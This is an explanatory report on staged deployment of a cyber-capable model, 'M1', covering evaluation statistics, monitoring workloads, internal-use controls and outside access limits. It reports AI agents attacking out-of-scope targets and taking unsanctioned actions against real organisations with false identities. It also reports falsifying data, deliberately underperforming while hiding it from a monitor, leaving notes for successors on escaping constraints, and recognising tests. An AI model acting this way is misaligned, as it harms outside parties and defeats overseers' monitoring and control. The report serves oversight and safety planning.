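OpenAI's system card reports another set of results from AISI. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. It is unclear why the 12% differs from the 29.2%, and neither number is a general rate at which Astra attacks people. The fall to 0.4% may be more useful to a laboratory, because it shows how much clear instructions can help, though they do not solve the problem completely.

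Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. M1 could easily face the same situation in a laboratory where software answers most of an agent's messages. If M1 asks to go beyond its instructions, the automatic answer should be no until a person has reviewed the request.

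### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that reviewers give M1 300 ordinary tasks and it never attacks anything outside its instructions. Let *p* be the true chance of a failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

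The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If M1 completes 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000 such runs, it could still be as high as 0.1%. If staff then gave 100,000 tasks to M1, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 failures. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests would not have shown that.

Reviewers would need about 300,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one expected failure in 100,000 tasks. Long, realistic exercises are too expensive for that. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and 300,000 would cost about $50 million. Simulated tasks can be much cheaper, but they are less like real work.

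The upper limit on the failure rate is higher when reviewers see failures. AISI saw 2 failures in 500 runs, so the estimated failure rate is 0.4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.3%.

Apollo had a longer clean record, from a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the formula, the upper limit for those 20,000 runs is 0.015%. But Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had so little time. The formula accounts for chance in the results but cannot correct for a poor choice of runs.

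### Why test runs may not represent use

Reviewers can underestimate what M1 can do if they give it too little time or computing power. AISI found that its measurements of what agents could do changed when it raised the cap on their computing power. If reviewers give M1 an hour per program and an engineer later leaves it running all weekend, the engineer may find abilities that the review missed.

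A model could also deliberately underperform on tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed deliberately. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed deliberately. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra did, the company would probably be unable to detect it reliably.

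The choice of tasks can change which of two models looks worse. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI got the opposite ranking when it had both models redo, in a simulated workspace, the last step of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as getting around a security control, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

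Both results may be right. AISI's exercises were hard, and other attempts at them had already failed. Models seem to start looking for forbidden routes in that situation. Most office coding is easier. M1's reviewers should use both kinds of task, because staff who want help finding software flaws will sometimes give M1 a program in which it can find none. Nobody has used M1 for work yet, so there are no past tasks to replay, but reviewers could use some that staff gave to an older model.

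It is also hard to keep a model from noticing that it is in a test. Astra mentioned a possible test in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still worked out that it was at AISI and inferred who was operating it.

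*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes more convincing scenarios, which none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. But Astra later spotted inaccuracies in AISI's September simulation, so reviewers need to check their scenarios again with each new model.

AISI could not rule out that Astra attacked only when it correctly judged its targets to be fake. However, a model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones can do as much damage as one that recognizes them as real. AISI pointed to earlier incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then took out-of-scope actions.

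### When the review itself causes harm

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Another company had provided the test environment, and a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet.

AISI had its own incident that month, which it disclosed in August. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated networks and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

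AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers to measure their full ability. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some of the instructions contained errors that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

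The activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour days earlier. AISI has since begun to add such monitoring, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Those runs were not independent, so the 3/*n* rule would not apply to them. M1's reviewers should give every run a fresh environment with no way to pass anything to later runs.

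Moving the review outside the laboratory also creates a risk of theft, because the evaluator's systems may be easier to break into than the developer's. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, published a study of this problem with support from Google. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* (Compare the Cloud) gives the study's main finding as a serious security weakness in evaluators' access, with no common framework for granting that access. This is a strong reason to have outside reviewers use M1 on the laboratory's own machines, although they would lose some independence because the laboratory could watch them work.

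AISI ran its December tests with the internet off, but a network configuration mistake initially gave the models more access than AISI had intended. This time the mistake affected only the measurement and put no outsider at risk. Similar mistakes are likely to recur, so reviewers need an environment in which no single mistake can connect M1 to the outside world.

### Findings that should keep M1 out of local-only

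M1's skill at finding flaws need not stop the move by itself, because staff want M1 for that skill and the laboratory has already classified it as dangerous. The findings below should stop the move.

| Finding | What the laboratory does before it considers the move again |
|---|---|
| M1 is capable enough to belong at a higher threshold than researchers had thought | Returns M1 to research-only and classifies it again |
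| M1 attacked, deceived or got around a control without instructions to do so, in conditions that staff could plausibly create | Finds the cause, fixes it and has reviewers test M1 on new scenarios |
| The upper limit on M1's failure rate is above the level that the laboratory fixed in advance | Pays for more runs, or makes M1 safer and starts the count again |
| M1 often recognised the tests, or reviewers suspect that it held back | Commissions more realistic tests; until then, counts the clean runs as weak evidence |
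| Reviewers did not get the versions, reasoning or time they had asked for | Provides them and extends the review |
| M1 reached something outside the review environment | Stops all runs, repairs the environment and checks earlier runs for the same behaviour |

The laboratory should choose its acceptable failure rate before testing begins, as with the capability thresholds. Suppose it chooses 0.1% for M1, and reviewers see one unrequested attack in 3,000 runs. The observed rate is 0.03%, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.16%, so M1 stays in review-only. If researchers then retrain M1 to remove the fault, it goes back to research-only for short tests, and the reviewers restart their count from zero. They should use new scenarios, because M1 may have learned only to pass the old ones.

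## Local-only: approving use by the lab's own staff

When the reviewers have found none of these problems, the laboratory has to decide whether its own staff may use M1 for work. This is a significant step even though M1 never leaves the company. The reviewers worked with copies and simulations, but an engineer who wants M1 to repair the laboratory's software will give it the real code, passwords for the systems it has to test, and a network connection to reach them.

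### Why internal use is a deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, describes several ways internal deployment can differ from a public release. The internal version may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions. Some employees and some other AI systems get access that no customer would. The company can also apply the model to its most valuable work, especially AI research.

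People outside the company can still get hurt. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face break-in to a new aircraft crashing onto people on the ground during a test flight. The article also warns about malicious employees, since researchers often work with versions of a model that have no guardrails. An intruder in the company's network could use those versions too.

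The laboratory wants M1 to search the laboratory's systems for flaws, but those systems include the software that monitors and confines M1. If an engineer asks M1 for a routine check of the whole codebase, M1 could find ways to bypass its own controls. The laboratory should block M1's access to that software and have people or an older model check it.

A model used inside the lab can also influence its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes most of it. Transformer explains how a model in that position could do damage without escaping, by altering the code that runs an experiment, hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards dead ends. Researchers would struggle to notice, because they run experiments when they don't know the right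 answer. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints.

### Apollo's proposal

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two outcomes. In the first, a company automates AI research with a model that it doesn't know is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The model gains more and more access to the company's resources while nobody detects or controls what it is doing. In the second, AI speeds up a company's research so much that the company accumulates, out of public sight, enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

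They also expected companies to release less over time and keep their best systems for themselves, for competitive gain. That has happened only in part. On July 15, 2026, the cut-off date for Anthropic's most recent *Risk Report*, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. But the company has kept releasing new versions of its top models since then, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

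The proposal combines several incomplete protections so that one may stop what another misses. Companies would test a model for scheming before internal use. They would give each employee only the access their job requires, possibly with security clearance for the highest level. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions and enforce the rules. The company would write a system card (a summary of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) before internal use begins, and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. Companies and governments would also plan together for emergencies that these protections fail to prevent.

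Much of this suits M1, even though M1 is far from automating AI research. Tiered access matters most, because a security engineer and a payroll programmer have very different needs for attack code. The worry about hidden power also applies on a small scale, because a laboratory that ran M1 on other people's software could secretly accumulate working attacks. This is one reason the local-only state limits M1 to the laboratory's own systems.

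The new bodies are the weak part of the proposal. If the team and the board both report to the executive who wants M1 in use by Monday, they add meetings but little protection. The laboratory could do nearly as well with one named person who can refuse approval, whose bonus does not depend on the product, and whose refusals go to the company's directors. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had very little public information about what companies did internally. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published more.

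### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment and publishes its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is low. In an April 2026 update on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic described the danger as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. It gave the example of a model that alters the results of AI safety research.

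In its February report, Anthropic argues first from prior expectations, which it bases on its experience with earlier models, what its training rewards, and the difficulty of producing research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. If hidden bad aims are hard to create deliberately, they are less likely to appear by accident. Anthropic also tested the models themselves and reported no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and only limited misalignment that depended on context.

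Both claims are reasonable, but both get weaker as models improve. Experience with earlier models is a poorer guide to a much more capable one. The alignment tests have the same weakness that reviewers encountered with Astra, which often suspected it was being tested.

Anthropic's own ratings have risen accordingly. In April, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August it had raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise a rating, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised this one for that reason, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

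*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the August report, notes that Anthropic made its misalignment argument more formal than its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, picks out two weaknesses that Anthropic disclosed in those other areas. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had saturated (models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart). It had also found a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had lasted eleven months. An argument for internal use may rely on a safeguard that has stopped working without anyone noticing, so M1's laboratory should send its classifier a few forbidden requests every day and raise an alarm if one gets through.

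thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but thought better of Anthropic for making them. The oddest part of the report is a review by one of the company's own models. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. A review like that may catch mistakes cheaply. It can't count as independent evidence that Anthropic's models are safe, and it was itself an internal deployment with very broad access.

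For M1, the laboratory can borrow the structure of Apollo's current assessment at OpenAI. According to thezvi, a team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. M1's reviewers can examine all except the claim about internal use.

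To seek approval, the team that wants M1 could first write down the jobs it has in mind and the smallest set of tools that would do them. The reviewers would then say which of the claims they could support for that configuration, and how strongly. The security staff would try to misuse the proposed permissions, starting from an ordinary employee's account. The person with the power to refuse would decide only after these steps. Approval would cover a first group of users for a limited time, because the evidence for the missing claim can only come from watching them work.

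### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

Once staff can connect a model to more of the company's systems, the sandbox used during research protects less, so OpenAI relies on alignment, controls built into its systems, and live monitoring. According to IT之家, these should prevent security bypasses, data leaks, and transfers of sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

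It also tests how reliably monitors can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. This test matters for internal use because a laboratory that no longer runs the model in a sandbox has to see what the model is doing.

OpenAI's description is stronger on controls than on the standard for approval. OpenAI evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient, but says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions. The safety-case guidelines it published in September don't supply that standard, because they cover only reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Anthropic has given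 the risk an overall rating, which outsiders can dispute. A laboratory with M1 should publish both the controls it uses inside the company and the failure rate it is prepared to accept.

### What 14 days can show

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at developing later ones, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. "Full" suggests that some staff could use it in the meantime, which would be consistent with a staged rollout.

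Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits of this kind as one of five principles for legislation. They are meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model improves its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. He argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

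A 14-day wait slows development only modestly. If a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days, the wait takes up about 16% of the interval, and researchers can keep using the previous model throughout. A 60-day wait would take up two thirds. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that researchers from METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that they attributed much of the change to help from AI. Compared with a change of that size, two weeks without the newest model will make little difference.

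The wait is even less useful as a test period, because the 14 days begin when training ends. If M1's reviewers took two weeks, the wait would be over before any engineer had used M1 for work.

Suppose instead that staff start on the first day. Ten engineers give M1 a total of 1,000 tasks a week, and M1 takes a serious unauthorised action, such as copying passwords to somewhere they don't belong, once in every 20,000 tasks. After 14 days there is only about a 10% chance that this has happened. If the whole company gave M1 100,000 tasks a week, the laboratory would learn a lot about M1, but it could expect about ten such actions in the same time.

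Two weeks is enough to reveal common problems, such as permissions that are too wide or a monitor that flags ordinary work. Real use can also expose problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access. Persistence makes such a model useful but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. But if each task takes three days, M1 can finish only four in a row within the 14 days. Damage to research may go unnoticed for much longer, perhaps until a later model misbehaves and somebody rechecks the experiments.

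Alignment, security and safety work is exempt from the rule and can use the new model at once, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives to coding agents, one of which ignored a rule in capital letters. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic could enforce the wait by withholding access. But plenty of research helps with both safety and capability. For instance, a better way to find errors in a model's code makes the model both safer and better at programming. An outside evaluator would need to see the requests for access to tell whether the exemption was so broad that the rule restricted very little.

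### An hour to respond

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI's monitors and the time limits it set in August 2026 for responding to them. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of one). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the order of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

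OpenAI applied these rules to training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools. The default is important because it lets a responder who is unsure stop the activity without first proving that something is wrong.

When a model in training got online in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday. This was faster than the limits require. A response within an hour would probably have been soon enough in July too, but a model with permission to change live systems can delete a database or publish a password in seconds, too quickly for any alert to prevent it. The laboratory should make M1 wait for a person's approval before any action that nobody can undo, and rely on monitoring for the rest.

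If M1's tasks cost an average of $2 each in computing and staff give it 100,000 tasks a week, computing would cost $200,000 a week. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20%, which would be about $40,000 a week, or $2 million a year. That is a lot for a small laboratory, but less than the cost of one bad incident.

### M1's alerts

Suppose the whole company uses M1, for 100,000 tasks a week, and it takes a serious unauthorised action in one task in 20,000. Suppose also that its monitor detects 90% of these actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary tasks.

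| What happens in a week | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 takes a serious action | 100,000 ÷ 20,000 | 5 times |
| The monitor raises a true alert | 5 × 90% | 4.5 times |
| The monitor misses a serious action | 5 × 10% | 0.5 times, or once every two weeks |
| The monitor raises a false alert | 99,995 × 0.1% | About 100 times |

Reviewers could easily miss a failure rate this low. If they ran 3,000 tests, they would have about an 86% chance of seeing no serious action.

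The monitor wrongly flags just one ordinary task in a thousand, but ordinary tasks so outnumber bad ones that only one alert in 23 is real. Responders who have dismissed 22 false alarms will tend to expect another, and a busy one may stop reading carefully. The laboratory can counter this by staging a few realistic incidents unannounced and checking whether the responders catch them.

If each alert takes 30 minutes to investigate, the week's alerts take about 52 hours. One full-time responder and a part-time helper may not be enough, even if their combined hours cover that total. If most of the work happens in a 50-hour working week, alerts arrive about twice an hour, and a responder working alone would always be busy and still fall behind. As the queue grew, OpenAI's 30-minute limit would force the laboratory to pause tasks because nobody had looked at them in time.

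So M1 needs two people on duty during those 50 hours and one during the other 118, since agents also run at night. That makes 218 hours a week, or six people working 40 hours each, with little left over for holidays and illness. They must be able to read attack code and know the laboratory's systems well, and most engineers with those skills would rather build things. A laboratory that can't hire them should let fewer people use M1.

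A second automated filter could reduce the workload. If it correctly dismissed 90% of the false alerts but also wrongly dismissed 5% of the true ones, people would see about 14 alerts a week, nearly a third of them real. The number of serious actions missed would rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 a week. The filter may still be worth adding, because a person who sees 14 alerts can look at each one properly, but whoever decides to add it should know that it increases the number of serious actions missed.

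More responders would not reduce the misses, because the monitor sends no alert for an action it misses. At one miss every two weeks, the monitor would miss 26 of M1's serious actions in a year. The laboratory could train M1 to misbehave less often, improve the monitor, or remove permissions so that a missed action does less damage. Only removing permissions works the same day.

### Whether limits slow down safety work

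Safety staff can fairly complain about all this, because they need the strongest models both to study and to use. A delay also leaves the laboratory's own software vulnerable. According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei said this number was typical of what AI was now uncovering across the industry. If M1 could find thousands of similar flaws, each week without it gives intruders more time to find them first.

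Anthropic's exemption for safety work is one answer to this complaint, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's account of the risk. The example in its April update was a model that altered the results of safety research. If that is the worry, safety research is a strange use to exempt from the wait. Mistakes in that research can also do lasting harm, because the laboratory uses the results to decide whether later models are safe.

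Safety and security teams should get M1 first, but with few permissions. For example, M1 can read a copy of a program and suggest a repair, which a security engineer then tests and applies by hand. Working this way gives the laboratory most of the benefit on the first day. When M1 helps with an experiment whose result could be used to approve a model for wider use, someone should repeat the decisive part without M1, using an older model or their own code.

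Some delay will remain, and it may sometimes be a mistake. A serious flaw that M1 would have found could go unfixed for another month. If the laboratory learns of an attack in progress, the person who approves M1's use should be able to give the response team access within hours, for that job only.

### A rollout by team and permission

The laboratory can widen M1's use by adding people and tools, but it should avoid adding many of both at once. If alerts double after 500 new users arrive and M1 gains access to live systems in the same week, nobody will know which change caused the increase. Each new tool also creates a new configuration, so researchers and reviewers must test the tools for each stage of the plan below before that stage starts. The numbers in the plan are assumed.

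| Stage | Who uses M1 | What M1 may do | Tasks before the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten security engineers | Read copies of code and suggest repairs; no passwords, no network | 2,000, over two weeks |
| 2 | The whole security team and some safety researchers | Also run code on isolated test machines | 60,000, over six weeks |
| 3 | Engineers across the company | Also change shared code after a person approves, with passwords that expire after each task | 600,000, over six weeks |
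| 4 | Researchers working on later models | Also edit training and testing code, with a second person checking each change | A separate approval, renewed every three months |

Tasks are a better measure than days because the laboratory learns very little from a fortnight with few tasks. At the assumed rate of one serious action in 20,000 tasks, stage 1 would probably reveal nothing about rare behaviour. Its main purpose is to find badly chosen permissions and a noisy monitor. In stage 2 the laboratory could expect three serious actions, with about a 93% chance that the monitor would catch at least one. If any serious action stops the rollout until researchers have found and fixed the cause, M1's rollout would probably stop in stage 2, while M1 is on an isolated test machine. Without the earlier stages, the laboratory would find the same fault in its live code.

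The opposite complaint is that eight weeks on the first two stages is too long for a laboratory whose rivals are only months ahead or behind. The laboratory could reach 60,000 tasks sooner by having more of the security team use M1 in stage 2. Requiring fewer tasks would also save time, but the laboratory would then know less about M1 when it gave every engineer access.

At each stage, the laboratory should record the number and type of tasks, the tools M1 used, every alert, what the responder decided, and how long the decision took. It should also count M1's requests for permissions it didn't have, and how many of them staff granted. If engineers approve 99% of M1's requests within two seconds, they are probably not reading them. These records should be stored where neither M1 nor its users can edit them. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended tamper-proof storage for the records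 of agents in training.

The monitor's detection rate is harder to measure, because the laboratory doesn't know what the monitor missed. Reading a random sample of tasks hardly helps. If there is one missed action in 200,000 tasks, a person reading 1,000 tasks a week would expect to find one in about four years. A better method is to plant harmless imitations of serious actions and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for actions like those is probably between 83% and 94%. M1's own attempts may be harder to spot than any the staff invent, so the staff should add any real miss discovered by other means to the next set.

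## Bounded deployment: writing the limits on outside use

If M1 works well for the laboratory's own staff, other organisations will want it too. A bank or a browser maker could use M1 to find flaws in its software before attackers do. But the laboratory has much less control over outsiders than over employees. It didn't set up their computers, it can't see most of what they do with M1's answers, and it may know little about the person behind an account.

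*Bounded deployment* is outside use under written limits that the laboratory can enforce and withdraw. To test whether a deployment is bounded, the laboratory can ask four questions about each limit:

- Is the rule precise enough that two people would agree on whether a user had broken it?
- Can the laboratory check whether users are keeping to it?
- Does something other than the user's promise enforce it?
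- Can the laboratory withdraw the permission, and does access then really stop?

The rule "Customers may use M1 only for defence" does badly on this test because everyone would sign it, and people disagree about whether defence includes writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real. "M1 opens only the repositories on this list" does much better because software can block access to any other repository. Rules that depend on a promise are still worth having, since they give the laboratory grounds to close an account or sue. But the laboratory should assume that some customers will break them when it estimates M1's risk.

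### Who may use it

Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, has two tiers. Blue covers everyday defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red adds authorised attacks, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses).

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains how a company joins. Persona, an identity-checking firm, verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. Red customers must also use single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's system and lose access when the employer closes their account. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must prove their identity and use a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

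None of this stops a dishonest employee of an honest company, or malware on a laptop whose owner has already logged in. Vetting also misclassifies some companies. Suppose 200 organisations apply to use M1 and 2 of them are fronts for criminals. If vetting catches 90% of fronts and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, there is a 19% chance that at least one front gets in, and the laboratory turns away about 10 real defenders.

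Wrongful rejection has already happened at OpenAI, which admits that a technical fault in its verification led it to remove some individuals' Blue access. It says that reapplying doesn't guarantee they will get it back. On OpenAI's user forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one person describes losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new check. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision, but M1's laboratory should have somebody who can.

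Limits by country are harder to apply than to write. A network address shows only where a connection seems to come from, and anyone can rent one abroad. Identity documents are better evidence, but a person may be outside their country of nationality. When a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, perhaps because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

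### Purpose and functions

OpenAI lets Daybreak customers test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. It asks for legal attestations but doesn't rely on them alone. In November 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model that it rated Critical. The model comes with checks on whether its behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within scope. Without the usual safety instructions, it went out of scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

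Keeping a model within scope gives little protection if the customer lies about the scope. A hired tester and an extortionist with a forged letter of permission may ask for the same attack on a database. For better proof, M1's laboratory can give the customer a verification code and require them to place it in the system or repository that M1 will examine. This works for private software, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own repository, add the code, and ask M1 for flaws that affect everyone who uses the program. For open-source software, the laboratory should therefore require the code to appear in the project's official repository, which only its maintainers control.

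Limits on functions are easier to enforce because they don't depend on what a user intends. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, complied with 95.0% of a set of advanced requests, such as requests for exploit chains. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access.

The two figures for Sol differ only slightly, even though Blue turns off the separate systems that screen requests. Nearly all the remaining refusals must therefore come from the model's own training. If M1's laboratory plans to remove a classifier for trusted customers, it needs to know how much M1 will refuse without the classifier. Some users will also find ways past refusals. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to do this, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, leaving 8.5% for other safeguards to stop.

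A function limit can also fail because somebody forgets a setting. With earlier models, when a developer with Daybreak access sent a request without specifying a tier, OpenAI's API defaulted to the highest tier available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, the API applies the standard safeguards to such requests. M1's extra functions should be off by default too, even for approved customers.

### Where, how much and for how long

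While M1 runs on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory can watch it and stop it. It can also restrict where requests come from. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, but an intruder already inside the customer's network has an approved address. Customers also have to turn on Daybreak separately for each internal project.

The model's commands may also run on the customer's machines, even though the model doesn't. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to isolate these machines from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen. Advice is too weak for M1 after the break-ins of July 2026. The laboratory should supply the sealed environment and have customers send their code there.

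OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements don't mention any cap on use for safety reasons, although a cap is easy to enforce. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying TechCrunch, gives figures that could help set one. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, or about $1,270 each. At that price, a customer with a monthly limit of $10,000 could find about eight. A cap can keep a single dishonest customer from collecting hundreds of flaws before anyone notices, but it can't prevent misuse, because one flaw may be enough for a serious attack and the price will probably fall.

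An end date makes the laboratory reconsider whether to allow outside use. OpenAI, for example, will remove the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older restricted model, on February 1, 2027. The simplest way to enforce an end date is to issue credentials that expire on that day. This most often fails because the credentials renew automatically.

The laboratory must also be able to end access early. Changes to a Daybreak project's settings can take up to 15 minutes to apply, though OpenAI may have a faster way to block an account in an emergency. An agent can do a lot in 15 minutes, so M1 needs a stop that works within seconds.

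### Logs and passing access on

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' services. It does this because some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless. It says it will record every time a person looks at the data and won't use the data for training.

Many businesses would prefer that the developer keep none of their data. OpenAI requires separate approval for "zero data retention", and customers who have it must generally set up an additional system, Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

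Logs are useful only if somebody reads them and the laboratory keeps them long enough. If a customer used M1 to find a flaw in January and exploited it in April, investigators could not connect the two using a 30-day log. Longer logs are more valuable to a thief because they contain more descriptions of unrepaired flaws. M1's laboratory should encrypt its logs, keep them for about six months, and delete the details of a flaw once its repair has reached users.

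OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access, using it to run outsiders' requests, or building it into products for their own customers. Named accounts and approved networks help enforce this, but a customer could still relay a stranger's requests from an approved computer. Sudden changes in request volume, working hours or subject may reveal this. A customer could also pass on the ability by training another model on M1's answers. Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 to detect this practice, known as distillation.

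### Four arrangements compared

On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview at the US government's request. Earlier that month, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get access within days. The table gives Anthropic's terms as of June 2026 and the Astra and Daybreak terms as of late November.

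| Limit | GPT-5.6 Sol preview | GPT-6 Astra | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A small group of partners, whose participation OpenAI shared with the government | Paying customers; only approved Red organisations get reduced refusals | Mythos 5: vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers; Fable 5: the public | Vetted organisations; individuals for Blue only |
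| Purpose | General work, and testing the safeguards | General work; authorised security work with reduced refusals | Mythos 5: defending important software; Fable 5: general work | Security work on systems the customer owns or may test |
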